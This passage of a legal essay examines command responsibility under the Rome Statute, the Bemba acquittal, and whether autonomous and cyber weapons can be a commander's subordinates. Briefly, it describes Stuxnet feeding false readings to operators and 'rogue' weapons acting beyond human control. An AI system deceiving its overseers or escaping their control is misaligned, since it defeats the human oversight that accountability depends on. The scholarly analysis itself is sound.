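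Even on this reading, the Blaškić passage protects commanders who exercised due diligence and still did not learn of the crimes. A commander who set up a sensible reporting system and followed up on reports, but was deceived by subordinates, would have a defence.

Article 28(b) covers all other superiors, such as ministers and civilian officials, and is much harder for prosecutors to satisfy. They must prove that the superior knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. Neither negligence nor a vague warning is enough. The crimes must also concern activities within the superior's effective responsibility and control. The pre-trial judges noted that the drafters had deliberately been stricter with military commanders because of the kind of responsibility they hold. The Yugoslavia and Rwanda statutes made no such distinction, which is why the appeals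 judges could assess Bagilishema, a mayor, under the same wording as a general.

### One vague report

Suppose the commander responsible for a prison camp receives a short note from a medical orderly, reporting that some prisoners have bruises and that the guards are said to be rough with them. The note gives no names or dates. The commander has effective control over the guards but files the note, makes no inquiry, and takes no other action. The guards have been beating prisoners for weeks, and they continue.

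| Standard | Would the commander meet the knowledge requirement? |
|---|---|
| High Command, 1948 | Probably not. Ignoring one vague note is careless, but hard to describe as acquiescence. |
| Hostages, 1948 | Probably. The note is plainly inadequate, and the commander should have demanded a fuller report. |
| Medina, 1971 | Only if other evidence shows that the commander actually knew. |
| First Additional Protocol, Article 86 | Doubtful. A court would have to find that the note should have led the commander to conclude that guards were beating prisoners. |
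| Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals | Probably for cruel treatment, if the note was alarming enough to justify inquiry. Not for torture, since nothing in it suggests why the guards were beating people. |
| Rome Statute, Article 28(a), as read in 2009 | Probably. A diligent commander would have inquired, and an inquiry would have uncovered the beatings. |
| Rome Statute, Article 28(b) | No, if the superior is a civilian. The note does not clearly indicate crimes. |

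The standards differ more sharply if the commander has told the camp not to bother headquarters with reports about prisoners, so the orderly never writes the note. This commander is more at fault than the one who filed the note. Yet this commander has no information in their possession, so under Čelebići the prosecution would have to prove that the commander was deliberately avoiding knowledge. Under Article 28(a), as the pre-trial judges read it, the lack of a reporting system itself counts as negligence.

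Or suppose the orderly writes a detailed, damning report, which lies unopened in a tray. The Yugoslavia tribunal would treat the commander as on notice because the report was available. A civilian superior at the ICC might escape liability, since it is difficult for a superior to consciously disregard a report they have not read.

### Bemba's conviction and acquittal

What eventually decided Bemba's case was a different element of command responsibility, the failure to take necessary and reasonable measures.

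In 2016 the trial judges unanimously convicted Bemba as a military commander and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. His lawyers argued in the *Prosecutor v Jean Pierre Bemba Gombo Appellant Brief* (2016) that he had not actually known of the crimes and that the trial judges had confused actual knowledge with the "should have known" standard.

The trial judges counted eight responses by Bemba to the allegations, including two inquiries, a court-martial, a speech to the troops, letters to a United Nations representative and a human rights federation, and a mission to the town of Sibut. They thought very little of these responses. Investigators in the first inquiry did not question suspects about murder or pursue reports of rape, and only seven soldiers stood trial, all for pillaging minor items and small sums of money. At Sibut, armed MLC soldiers moved among the people being interviewed.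 The judges concluded that Bemba had mainly aimed to protect the MLC's image.

They added that he could have trained and supervised the troops properly, investigated seriously, issued clearer orders, dismissed offenders, moved soldiers away from civilians, and shared information with the local authorities. He could also have withdrawn the troops, which he first considered in November 2002, but the withdrawal took place only in March 2003.

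On 8 June 2018 the appeals judges reversed Bemba's conviction by three votes to two. The ICC said they did so because the trial judges had convicted him of some acts that were not part of the charges and had made errors in assessing the measures he took. The ruling on the charges reduced the case to one murder, the rape of twenty people and five acts of pillaging. The ruling on the measures led to his acquittal on these remaining crimes.

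#### What the appeal judges required of a commander

According to the majority in ICC (2018), commanders need not take every conceivable measure within their power. They may weigh costs and benefits, including the effect on military operations, and choose the least disruptive measure that can reasonably be expected to prevent or repress the crimes. Judges must avoid hindsight. Trial judges must also "specifically identify what a commander should have done", rather than just set a list of things the commander might have done beside a list of crimes. The accused does not have to prove that the measures taken were sufficient.

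The majority then found seven errors in the trial judgment. The most disputed finding was that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties Bemba faced as a "remote commander" with troops in a foreign country. MLC investigators had depended on the Central African authorities for help with such things as language and access to witnesses. The majority said the trial judges had also overlooked his claim, which the prosecution did not contest at trial, that he had written to the country's prime minister to request an international inquiry.

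The majority also found errors in how the trial judges had assessed the quality of Bemba's measures. It accepted that commanders must act in good faith, but saw nothing wrong with wanting to protect an army's reputation, since a commander can do that and still punish crimes. It also held that whoever sets up an inquiry is not automatically at fault for its shortcomings. The trial judges should have asked how serious the shortcomings were, whether Bemba knew of them, and whether he had the means and authority to correct them. They had also failed to explain how he had not empowered other MLC officials to investigate.

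The majority also objected that the trial judges had never estimated how many crimes the troops committed. It reasoned that measures that fail to stop five hundred crimes may still be adequate for twenty. And it held that the trial judges should not have relied on the possibility of moving troops away from civilians, because no one had told Bemba before the trial that this was part of the case against him.

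The majority did not decide whether Bemba knew or should have known of the crimes. It observed only that a court must judge a commander's measures by what the commander knew or should have known, and when. The majority therefore neither overturned nor confirmed the 2009 reading of Article 28.

#### Why the acquittal divided lawyers

Within weeks, International Justice Monitor (2018) reported that the acquittal had drawn harsh criticism. A contributor to ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* argued that the majority had decided the matter afresh, although appeal judges normally defer to the trial judges who heard the witnesses. The contributor also thought that the majority had set the bar for commanders "quite low", given that Article 28 demands "all" necessary and reasonable measures. Amnesty International's *Making sense of command responsibility* found that the passage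 on remote commanders raised issues that the judgment did not adequately address. It also found other serious problems in the trial judges' analysis of Bemba's measures that the appeal only partly dealt with.

The majority was right to insist that a court name the specific step a commander should have taken. The commission that condemned Yamashita had barely tried to do this.

The majority's treatment of distance is much less convincing. Distance makes it harder to find witnesses in a foreign city, but it does not stop a commander from training troops before they leave or ordering them home. The trial judges had called withdrawal a key measure, but the majority discussed it only as evidence of Bemba's motives. The argument from numbers is also weak, because the count of crimes was low partly as a result of the majority's own decision to remove many of the proven acts from the case. A commander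 has to respond to the allegations that come in during an operation, not to the crimes prosecutors prove years later. By the majority's own principle, the trial judges should have compared Bemba's measures with what he knew, or should have known, at the time.

ICC case law now requires commanders to do a lot to find out about crimes, at least on the 2009 reading, but rather less to act on what they find.

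### Recent cases

Two prominent convictions since then have rested on forms of liability other than command responsibility. In October 2025 the ICC convicted Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, a militia leader, of crimes in Darfur. Völkerrechtsblog's *Echoes of Darfur* explains that the judges relied on Article 25 of the Rome Statute, holding him liable for committing crimes jointly with others and for ordering or inducing them.

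The Kosovo Specialist Chambers, a court in The Hague for crimes connected with the Kosovo war, convicted the former guerrilla leader Hashim Thaçi and three others in September 2026. According to the court's *Hashim Thaçi and co-defendants found guilty of war crimes* (2026), all four had contributed significantly to a common criminal purpose of targeting perceived opponents. Their sentences range from 13 to 25 years. *Flawed, but Forward* (Trampe and Stephan, 2026) criticises the judges' broad use of joint criminal enterprise, under which people who share a criminal plan are responsible for the crimes that carry it out. Prosecutors who can prove a shared plan have less need to argue about what a superior should have known.

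ICC judges have cited superior responsibility in arrest warrants. In June 2024 they issued warrants for Sergei Shoigu, Russia's former defence minister, and General Valery Gerasimov, partly for failing to control their forces. In November 2024 they issued warrants for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and the former defence minister Yoav Gallant, in part for their alleged responsibility as civilian superiors for attacks on civilians. The court kept the warrants secret, so the judges' reasoning on knowledge is not public. To convict either Israeli leader on that charge, prosecutors would have to prove actual knowledge or conscious disregard under Article 28(b).

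## The case for treating the machine as a subordinate

In Bemba's case, the judges applied Article 28 of the Rome Statute to a commander of human troops. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) argue in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* that the article can also cover the commander of a machine.

Their subject is autonomous cyber weapons, meaning software that selects and attacks targets in an enemy's computer networks without further human direction. Their example is Stuxnet, a worm that someone smuggled into Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, probably on a USB stick. The worm searched the plant's network for particular models of Siemens controller and altered their programming so the centrifuges spun too fast for too long and broke. It also recorded normal sensor readings and fed them back to the operators, who believed everything was working. The network had no connection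 to the internet, so whoever released Stuxnet could not contact it afterwards. Stuxnet was not used in an armed conflict, but a similar weapon could be.

Soldiers, like autonomous machines, make their own decisions, but they still have commanders. A sergeant clearing a house, for example, chooses when to fire. Buchan and Tsagourias think that soldiers count as subordinates because they work inside a system of command and control, which consists of people, equipment, training, procedures and legal authority. This system lets a commander plan, give directions, watch what happens and correct it, and it limits how far anyone inside it can act alone. A cyber weapon that an army has programmed and released, and can supervise, is part of the same system, so its relationship to the commander "resembles and replicates" that of a soldier. Buchan and Tsagourias acknowledge that commanders control soldiers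 through personal contact and military institutions but control weapons by technical means.

This argument requires only that the machine operate under someone who can direct and stop it, so the machine needs no consciousness or moral sense. That makes the argument harder to dismiss, but the argument also depends heavily on how far the commander can really direct and stop the machine.

### Effective control over a machine

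The trial judges in Bemba's case listed ten signs that a commander has effective control. Buchan and Tsagourias reproduce the list and conclude that most of the signs apply to cyber weapons. They mention orders, monitoring, replacement and withdrawal but do not check each sign in turn, and doing so gives a more mixed result.

| Sign of effective control | Does it carry over to a machine? |
|---|---|
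| Official position and actual tasks | Yes. This describes the commander, not the subordinate. |
| Power to issue orders, including orders to fight | Yes, as settings for targets, area and duration. |
| Capacity to make sure that orders are followed | Yes, if the commander can monitor the weapon and override it. |
| Power to reassign units or change the command structure | Yes. A commander can move a weapon to another unit or task. |
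| Power to promote, replace, remove or discipline members, and to start investigations | Partly. A commander can replace a weapon and have its faults investigated, but cannot promote or discipline it. |
| Authority to send forces into combat and withdraw them at any moment | Yes, as long as the connection works. |
| Independent control over weapons and communications equipment | Awkwardly, since the machine is itself a weapon. |
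| Control over finances | Hardly. Fighters depend on pay, and software does not. |
| Capacity to represent the forces in negotiations | Hardly. This shows that outsiders accept someone as the leader of a group of people. |
| Representing the ideology to which subordinates adhere | No. |

Several signs of a superior's control over people do not apply to machines, but their absence is not decisive because judges treat them only as evidence. The legal test is whether the superior has the material ability to prevent or punish crimes. Money, ideology and public standing help to prove that a militia leader controls fighters who could otherwise leave. Nobody needs such evidence for a weapon that an army owns. The inability to discipline a machine is a more serious problem, because punishment is one of the two abilities in the legal test.

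Buchan and Tsagourias think that whether a commander's other powers amount to effective control depends on how the weapon works. Its code may restrict it to certain targets in certain networks for a limited time, which makes its behaviour more predictable. A commander who watches it in real time may be able to change its instructions, correct a glitch, or shut it down if it behaves unexpectedly. They think it fair to say that such a weapon acts under the commander's effective control.

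The Bemba judges also listed signs that control is missing, including troops who ignore their orders. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that a weapon that hits the wrong target is not disobedient in this sense. Unlike a soldier who refuses an order, the weapon carries it out, but it processes the information differently from how the commander expected. On this view, the drone that destroyed farm machinery instead of armoured vehicles was still under command, though it carried out its orders badly.

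#### When a programmer counts as a commander

A commander may also lack control over troops if an intermediary stands between them. With a cyber weapon, the intermediary could be the programmer, who writes the code and may have to update it during an operation. Buchan and Tsagourias distinguish programmers who belong to the chain of command from those who do not.

A programmer inside the chain of command normally strengthens the commander's control by keeping the weapon working and reporting on what it does. The programmer is very unlikely to be a superior in the legal sense, because someone else decides when to release the weapon, what it should attack and when to withdraw it. Courts have consistently held that even strong influence over subordinates is not effective control.

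A programmer outside the chain of command can sometimes count as a commander, because the law recognises authority that people exercise in fact and allows several people to hold it at once. If a contractor writes the scenarios in which the weapon will attack, and an officer decides when and where to use it without questioning those scenarios, both have effective control and could be liable if the other elements are present. Buchan and Tsagourias expect this to be very rare. They exclude manufacturers, developers, junior programmers and the officials who approve a weapon for military use, though other laws may apply to them. Excluding them keeps the doctrine close to its original purpose but leaves out many of the people likely to know most about a weapon's faults.

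### Preventing and repressing

Buchan and Tsagourias think reports of a weapon's earlier mistakes can be enough to trigger the duty to take necessary and reasonable measures. They also give technical equivalents for the measures that courts expect for human troops.

Prevention begins with testing for a cyber weapon, as it begins with training for soldiers. The commander has to make sure someone has verified that the weapon works as expected, outsiders cannot tamper with it, and its communications are reliable. The weapon should have limits on where and how long it operates. Programmers can also give it a list of protected targets and make it issue warnings before it attacks. Someone should supervise it in real time.

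Buchan and Tsagourias argue that commanders must understand the weapon well enough to be confident that it will comply with the laws of war, and must be able to intervene if it does not. They do not expect commanders to check every line of code, which would be nearly impossible, or to predict everything the weapon will do.

A commander who learns that the weapon is about to attack a hospital's network must have it recoded or, if that would not be enough, deactivated. There may be no time for either. If the weapon is running in a closed network where nobody can reach it, Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that the commander may have to warn the enemy that it is there. This follows from the general rule that superiors must do what is within their power, though few commanders would do it willingly, because it means admitting to the operation and giving up the weapon.

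Punishment has no obvious meaning for software, but the Rome Statute requires commanders to "prevent or repress" crimes or refer them to the authorities. The Bemba trial judges defined "repress" broadly, using words such as "subdue" and "restrain". A commander can do this by patching the fault, sending the weapon back for reprogramming, or withdrawing it until it is safe to use. This part of the argument is much stronger at the International Criminal Court than under the statutes of the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals, which referred to punishing the perpetrators.

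A software fault may remain after the commander who was in charge when it first caused harm has left. Suppose a new commander takes over a cyber unit and discovers that one of its weapons attacked a civilian network the year before. Courts have so far held superiors liable only for crimes that subordinates commit while under their control. Buchan and Tsagourias think the new commander should still have a duty to reassess the weapon, reprogram it or take it out of service. They point out that a successor who knows about the attack and uses the weapon again also breaches the duty to prevent further crimes. The disagreement about successors therefore matters mainly when the new commander ignores the old attack but never uses the weapon again.

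Article 28 also requires that the crimes be "a result" of the superior's failure to exercise control properly. Buchan and Tsagourias do not think prosecutors need separate proof of causation. In their view, if a commander detects a malfunction in the code and can correct it but does not, that failure is itself the causal link to any crimes that follow.

### A crime without a guilty mind

The hardest problem in extending the doctrine to machines is still the lack of an underlying crime, since a machine seems to have no guilty mind. Buchan and Tsagourias offer two ways around this.

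One argument is that the machine does have the required mental state. The Rome Statute defines knowledge as awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will follow in the ordinary course of events. On this argument, a weapon has knowledge in a thin sense, because its sensors can detect a circumstance and its code can make the destruction of a target virtually certain.

Even if a court accepted this argument, it would not cover the drone strike. The drone's software may have registered that the strike would destroy whatever it hit, but it had classified the farm machinery as armoured vehicles. If the software has any knowledge, it is of an attack on a military target. The argument works only for a weapon that correctly identifies civilians and attacks them anyway.

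Buchan and Tsagourias themselves prefer another solution, which requires only the outward act. They separate the wrongfulness of an act from the blame of whoever performed it. On this view, directly attacking a civilian network is wrongful in itself and can trigger the commander's duties even if nobody is to blame for carrying it out.

Buchan and Tsagourias support this with several features of existing law. Commanders have to act before a crime is complete, when nobody can yet say whether all its elements are present. They also have to investigate before anyone knows who is guilty. A court can convict a superior without identifying individual soldiers, and Buchan and Tsagourias infer from this that the court does not need proof of those soldiers' state of mind. Courts have also applied the doctrine to subordinates who only assisted in a crime, and to crimes that were never completed.

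These points show that a commander's duty to act begins early, but that duty does not by itself create criminal liability if the feared crime never happens. A court can also establish a soldier's intent without knowing his name. If unidentified soldiers shot prisoners whose hands were tied, judges can infer that the soldiers meant to kill them.

The example of a mentally ill soldier who kills civilians is more persuasive. The illness may excuse the soldier, but Buchan and Tsagourias argue that a commander who could have prevented the killing and did not is still liable. They contrast this with a soldier who kills a civilian in self-defence. That killing is justified, so the commander has nothing wrongful to prevent. They argue that a machine is like the mentally ill soldier because it can do something wrongful without being to blame.

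The drone is closer to a healthy soldier who honestly mistakes a tractor for a tank. This soldier has not committed the war crime of attacking civilians, so on the ordinary view the commander has no underlying crime to answer for. If the outward act is enough for a machine, it is hard to see why it would not be enough for the soldier. The proposal would then make superiors liable for failing to prevent the honest mistakes of human troops, which is a much larger change than Buchan and Tsagourias describe.

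Buchan and Tsagourias rely most on the view that command responsibility punishes the superior's own failure to act, which trial judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal adopted in the Halilović case in 2005. The Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein*, a post on command responsibility and new weapons, quotes a similar statement that an accused superior "is not charged with crimes of his subordinates". If the offence is neglect of duty, the subordinate's guilt matters less. But Buchan and Tsagourias admit that the wording of Article 28 makes superiors liable for the crimes themselves, so their solution depends on the International Criminal Court adopting a reading that its statute does not favour.

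### Responsibility up the chain of command

Some philosophers reach a similar position without relying on Article 28. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke (2013) replies to Sparrow's argument that nobody can fairly bear responsibility for what an autonomous weapon does. Schulzke thinks Sparrow wrongly considers programmers, commanders and machines apart from the military hierarchy in which they work. A hierarchy distributes responsibility among people who make decisions at different levels, and it limits how much freedom they have at each level. If armies use autonomous weapons within a hierarchy, the weapons' creators and military and civilian superiors can bear responsibility for what the weapons do. Schulzke's account covers more people than that of Buchan and Tsagourias, who exclude most of a weapon's creators.

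In *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, a survey of the debate on lethal autonomous weapons, Oimann (2023) explains that when a superior delegates a task to someone with some discretion, the causal link between the order and the result weakens, but the superior still bears moral responsibility. Oimann also observes that writers who compare autonomous weapons to soldiers usually believe in a responsibility gap, while those who deny the gap usually compare them to ordinary weapons. Schulzke, Buchan and Tsagourias are unusual in using the comparison with soldiers to close the gap.

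However, armies do not always work as their organisation charts suggest. *A Moral Bind?*, an article on autonomous weapons and "institutional reality", criticises philosophers for neglecting this. An officer who expects blame for a weapon's mistakes has a reason not to record them, and a superior who depends on that officer's reports may not learn of them. The same happens with human troops, but a hierarchy distributes responsibility fairly only if the people in it pass on what they know.

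#### Control over a risk

*Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich, 2019) challenges the claim that commanders have no control over what autonomous weapons do. Under the paper's definition, commanders control an outcome if they can give an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if the outcome would not occur in any of those situations without the order.

A commander who orders a reliable weapon to bomb a particular compound at a particular time easily passes this test. A commander might instead order the weapon to patrol a large region and attack legitimate targets, with no communication during the mission. If the weapon bombs a vehicle, the commander did not control that bombing, because in similar situations the same order might have led it to bomb another vehicle or none. But the commander did control whether the weapon went out, and therefore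 whether anyone in the region was at risk. Himmelreich calls this broader result a probabilistic outcome and argues that control over it satisfies the principle that responsibility requires control.

Himmelreich gives the example of a killer who holds two victims and operates a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer does not control which victim dies, but is clearly responsible. The killer has bad intentions, so Himmelreich adds a case without them, in which a mountain rescue leader sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the attempt is dangerous. The climber and one ranger die. The leader may have made the right decision, but still has to answer for it.

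Commanders are answerable in the same way, in that other people can demand their reasons and perhaps an apology. Whether they also deserve blame depends on facts such as what evidence they had and whether they were reckless or negligent.

Himmelreich's argument is a good reply to Matthias, who was concerned with particular outcomes, but it is less useful to a prosecutor. Himmelreich compares the weapon to a subordinate soldier, but the argument does not need the comparison, because someone who fires artillery at a distant target also controls a risk without controlling exactly who dies. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) likewise treats AI as a further step in a development that includes long-range artillery and strategic bombing and leaves the moral structure of war fundamentally unchanged. That may be a reason to hold commanders responsible, but it does not make the weapon a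 subordinate. Effective control in law also requires more than the power to send a weapon out, because the superior must be able to prevent or punish what happens next.

### When control fades

Buchan and Tsagourias accept that command responsibility faces "serious challenges" as weapons become more autonomous. A fast weapon may strike before anyone can react, or send back more data than a commander can understand. If a weapon is inside an enemy's closed network, as Stuxnet was, the commander cannot communicate with it. Courts would have to decide case by case whether enough control remained. Buchan and Tsagourias rule out command responsibility for what they call a rogue weapon, which acts on its own initiative to pursue a goal outside the framework of command, because no one has effective control over it.

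For this they cite the Hadžihasanović appeal of 2008. The judges ruled that a Bosnian general had not had effective control over the El Mujahedin detachment, a unit that included foreign fighters, although his corps may have benefited from its presence. The judges also refused to infer that he had control from the fact that no one else had authority over the detachment. Similarly, even if an army benefits from a weapon that nobody can steer, and no other army is in charge of it, the weapon may have no superior in law.

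Akkuş (2023) is more pessimistic. In *Command Accountability for AI Weapon Systems in the Law of Armed Conflict*, Akkuş argues that hacking, programming errors and machine learning all reduce a commander's ability to stop an attack, and concludes that command responsibility is an unrealistic form of liability for these weapons.

On this point at least, the law would perversely reward the more dangerous choice, because a commander can be prosecuted as a weapon's superior if they supervise it closely, but not if they release a weapon that nobody can control.

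Buchan and Tsagourias can reduce the problem by keeping the category of rogue weapons small. Himmelreich distinguishes between an error of belief, where the weapon wrongly classifies its target as legitimate, and an error of intent, where it sets out to attack illegitimate targets. The strike on the farm machinery was an error of belief, so it would not make the drone rogue. The distinction will be harder to apply to a system that has changed its own parameters through learning, because engineers may be unable to tell what it was trying to attack.

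A better reply is that the commander had full control before releasing the weapon and could have prevented everything that followed by leaving it in storage. Buchan and Tsagourias remark that reasonable commanders would not deploy a weapon if they have no control over it, cannot reliably predict what it will do, or have not tested it. Himmelreich reasons similarly about errors of intent, treating the possibility that a weapon goes rogue as one more risk that the commander decides to take. But he leaves open how improbable an event can be and still count as part of that risk.

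Timing is also a problem. In 2009, the pre-trial judges in Bemba's case held that a superior must have effective control "at least when the crimes were about to be committed". If a drone attacks twenty minutes after take-off, a court could reasonably say that the crime was about to happen when the commander launched the drone. But a computer worm may do its damage months after release, long after the commander has lost contact with it. The reply therefore works for short missions but is weak for some of the cyber weapons that Buchan and Tsagourias had in mind.

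States could instead keep such weapons out of service. Seumas Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, argues for prohibiting weapons that operate without human supervision but accepts that some supervised weapons may be permissible under strict conditions. Matthew Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, proposes the doctrine as a model for defining "meaningful human control", a common term for the human involvement that a weapon should require. The powers on the Bemba list would then serve as design requirements, and an army would use only weapons that its commanders could direct, monitor and withdraw.

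Such a rule would help only if states followed it. If a commander broke it and released an uncontrollable weapon, the natural charge would be for that decision, and a prosecutor could bring it without calling the weapon a subordinate.

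## The case that a weapon cannot be a subordinate

Spadaro rejects the comparison between weapons and soldiers, even where a commander can watch a weapon, redirect it and call it back. Spadaro's three reasons concern the relationship between superior and subordinate, the underlying crime, and the duty to punish. Any one of them, if sound, would keep machines out of the doctrine, so each has to be assessed separately.

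### Control over a tool and control over people

Article 87 of the First Additional Protocol gives commanders duties regarding members of the armed forces under their command and "other persons under their control". The Rome Statute uses the terms "forces" and "subordinates", and a leading commentary defines "forces" as organised armed forces, groups and units. Spadaro concludes that the relationship between superior and subordinate can exist only between people.

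Buchan and Tsagourias point out that a commander can replace an autonomous weapon, withdraw it, or restrict it to certain targets and hours. Spadaro replies that commanders make the same decisions about every weapon. An officer may move a howitzer to another unit or forbid its use near a town, but no one considers the howitzer a subordinate.

Unlike a howitzer, whose crew chooses its targets, an autonomous weapon chooses its own. Spadaro addresses this difference with the military principle of responsible command, whose criminal counterpart is command responsibility. Commanders are supposed to train soldiers in the laws of war, and this training relies on the soldiers' common sense, basic morality, and ability to apply a general rule to a new situation. When training fails, the threat of punishment may still restrain them. Neither method works on software, so a commander can only trust that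 the developers built it to comply with the law.

Spadaro also argues from how armies delegate authority. The authority to use force passes down from the commander-in-chief to the private, and at each level a person accepts it together with the duty to use it lawfully, but a machine cannot accept that duty. The United States military's law of war manual likewise states that the rules on attacks impose obligations on persons, not weapons. In a study at the Dutch Ministry of Defence, military and civilian staff attributed more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a drone with a human operator, but Spadaro notes that this perception does not change the weapon's legal status.

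This argument is convincing as a reading of the existing treaties. The claim that the two kinds of control differ in quality would not persuade a doubter on its own, but the point about delegation explains why the treaties are about people. Command responsibility punishes superiors who fail to make others obey the law, and a drone has no legal obligations to obey. If commanders cannot delegate the authority to kill to a machine, though, they keep both that authority and the duty to use it lawfully. That is a reason to treat the commander as the weapon's user and charge the commander directly, although a prosecutor would then have to prove the commander's own intent or, where the law allows it, recklessness.

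### A crime complete in all its elements

Spadaro argues that a superior's liability derives from the underlying crime, which must be complete in all its elements, including mens rea. In Spadaro's view, a machine cannot form mens rea because it implies culpability, which only human beings can have, so a weapon would lack it even if it could be said to "know" what its sensors detect.

Buchan and Tsagourias try to avoid this requirement with the example of the mentally ill soldier. Spadaro traces the legal reasoning to Chantal Meloni, author of a book on command responsibility. On Meloni's account, the superior of a soldier with such an excuse must still prevent the killing and submit the matter to the authorities, because it is for them to decide whether the excuse is valid. The superior is relieved only of the duty to punish, because the soldier cannot be punished.

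Spadaro answers that excuses apply in exceptional circumstances to beings who are normally capable of guilt. A machine's inability to form a guilty mind is permanent and part of what it is. On this view, a rule for the rare soldier who cannot be blamed supports no conclusion about machines.

The contrast between exceptional and permanent does not fully explain why a machine differs from a person whom the law excuses. An eight-year-old is below the age of criminal responsibility in most countries. That rule covers all young children, so it is not an exceptional circumstance, yet it would be strange to let off a commander who sent the child to kill prisoners. Which part of the crime is missing matters more. The child and the mentally ill soldier usually mean to shoot their victim, so conduct and intention may both be present, and the law excuses them because of their age or illness. The machine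 has no intention, so there is no complete crime to excuse.

Put this way, Spadaro's second step succeeds against command responsibility as the Rome Statute words it, but it would be much weaker if courts treated the superior's neglect as a separate offence.

### The duty to punish

According to the trial judges in Bemba's case, Article 28 requires a superior to prevent crimes, repress them, and submit the matter to the competent authorities. Commanders with disciplinary power must use it. Those without it must propose a sanction to someone who has it, or pass the case to the judicial authorities. Spadaro argues that nobody can take any of these measures against a weapon. Since effective control is the ability to carry out all three duties, a person who could never carry out the last two lacks effective control and is therefore not the weapon's superior.

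This argument would also exclude some human subordinates. If a soldier kills a crowd of civilians and dies in the same explosion, the commander can no longer discipline him or send him for trial, but the soldier was still a subordinate. Spadaro could reply that the commander might have punished this soldier for something else, whereas no one can ever punish a machine. But the power to punish matters to the test because it is a means of controlling people, and an officer who can ground a drone with one command has more control over it than over any soldier. The definition of effective control that Spadaro quotes from the Bemba judgment also joins the three abilities with "or", which suggests that a commander need not have all of them.

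Taking a weapon out of service can also repress harm, in the broad sense the Bemba judges gave the word. Spadaro thinks reprogramming or deactivating a weapon hardly serves any of the purposes of punishment, which are retribution, deterrence, rehabilitation and incapacitation. That is true of retribution and deterrence but doubtful for incapacitation. Spadaro accepts that a court can incapacitate a company by revoking its licence to operate, and grounding a faulty drone has much the same effect.

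The duty to refer also still applies in part, because Article 28 requires the superior to submit "the matter", and a commander can report a strike so that investigators can find out whether an operator or programmer was at fault.

*Mind the Gap* (2015), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, draws a more modest conclusion from the same fact. Because nobody can punish a robot, its commander could be liable only for failing to prevent its acts. This is the better view, because the impossibility of punishment removes only one of the ways in which a superior can fail.

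### When the operator is innocent too

In Spadaro's view, command responsibility still applies between the people who use an autonomous weapon. If an operator deliberately sends one against a village, the operator has committed a war crime, and a superior who knew of the plan and did nothing is liable in the ordinary way.

The operator of an autonomous weapon may be innocent because they had no chance to intervene or could not understand why the software behaved as it did. The problem is worse with a swarm, in which many small weapons coordinate, because the operator cannot steer the swarm as a whole and can only change how the weapons respond to each other and to their surroundings. If the operator lacks mens rea for these reasons, there is no underlying crime, so the operator's superior is not liable either.

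In the case of the drone over the road, the operator committed no crime, so no superior in the chain of command, including the supervising officer and the general, has a subordinate's crime to answer for. A prosecutor could look for the underlying crime among the programmers instead, but would have to show that a programmer had the required state of mind and that the programmer's work caused the deaths. The prosecutor would also have to show a connection with an armed conflict, which may not have begun when the programmer wrote the code.

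If a soldier deliberately kills someone unlawfully, a court can try the soldier even if the superior knew nothing about it. Human Rights Watch points out that a court cannot try an autonomous weapon. Until something puts the commander on notice, neither the weapon nor the commander can be held to account, and the weapon might kill unlawfully several times. Human Rights Watch calls this an "accountability-free period". Spadaro accepts that a first malfunction may end this period, but the families of the first victims would still see neither held to account.

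Spadaro still opposes rewriting the doctrine to reach these cases, because a version that needed no guilty human subordinate would amount to a crime of negligence for whoever was "in putative control" of the weapon. That conflicts with the principle of no punishment without guilt. Spadaro would prefer states to keep a human in sufficient control of each weapon to be directly responsible for the wrongs it causes, so that a superior could be liable for that person's crimes. This is sensible advice for designing weapons, but it does not help a court when a state has ignored it.

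### From the gap to a ban

Human Rights Watch had started from similar premises eight years earlier. In a 2015 report, it argued that command responsibility fails for four reasons: the robot commits no crime, the commander often lacks knowledge, no one can punish the robot, and its speed or a lost connection may leave the commander without effective control. It reached a more drastic conclusion than Spadaro, that states should prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, meaning those that select and attack targets without meaningful human control.

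The report also considers whether victims could sue for damages instead. It uses the United States as its example because American law is generally friendly to plaintiffs. The government is immune from suits over policy choices, combat activities and harm abroad. A contractor is usually immune too if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew of.

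Even without these immunities, proving a defect would be hard. A court may infer a defect when a car's brakes fail, but it cannot infer one from civilian deaths, since the laws of war permit some incidental deaths and the weapon may have worked exactly as its makers intended.

A government could pay victims without requiring proof of fault, as some do for people injured by vaccines. Human Rights Watch doubts that many governments would agree to this. It also objects in principle that compensation is not accountability, because paying victims assigns no blame and does little to recognise that another person has wronged them.

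The report argues for a ban rather than limits on use because, it predicts, the limits would fail. Before states adopted the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions, defenders of the weapons often said that an army could lawfully fire them at a military target in an empty desert. But armies, including generally responsible ones, went on to use them widely in populated areas.

This is a real reason to distrust promises of restraint, but it has little to do with accountability. The argument from the accountability gap alone is weaker. As Human Rights Watch observes, the Geneva Conventions oblige states to prosecute grave breaches, such as wilfully attacking civilians. If nobody acted wilfully, there may be no grave breach and so no duty to prosecute. An argument from the gap to a ban must also assume that a weapon is unacceptable whenever it can cause a death for which no individual is punishable.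 Few existing weapons would meet that standard, because shells go astray and pilots make honest mistakes.

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) bases the case on human rights law, including victims' right to a remedy. It again finds command responsibility "ill suited" to autonomous weapons, and adds that operators cannot understand or predict systems built on deep learning. But it proposes a different solution from before, a treaty that would prohibit some systems and regulate the others. The prohibition would cover weapons that operate without meaningful human control and weapons that target people. For other systems, the treaty would require that operators understand them and can intervene, and would limit where, for how long and against what operators may use them. The report counted at least 129 countries in favour of negotiating a treaty to prohibit and regulate autonomous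 weapons.

The new position is easier for states to accept, but it leaves part of the gap open. A trained operator might make an informed decision to use a permitted, well-tested weapon that then destroys a bus full of civilians. The operator would have been in control, but no one would have had the mens rea for a war crime.

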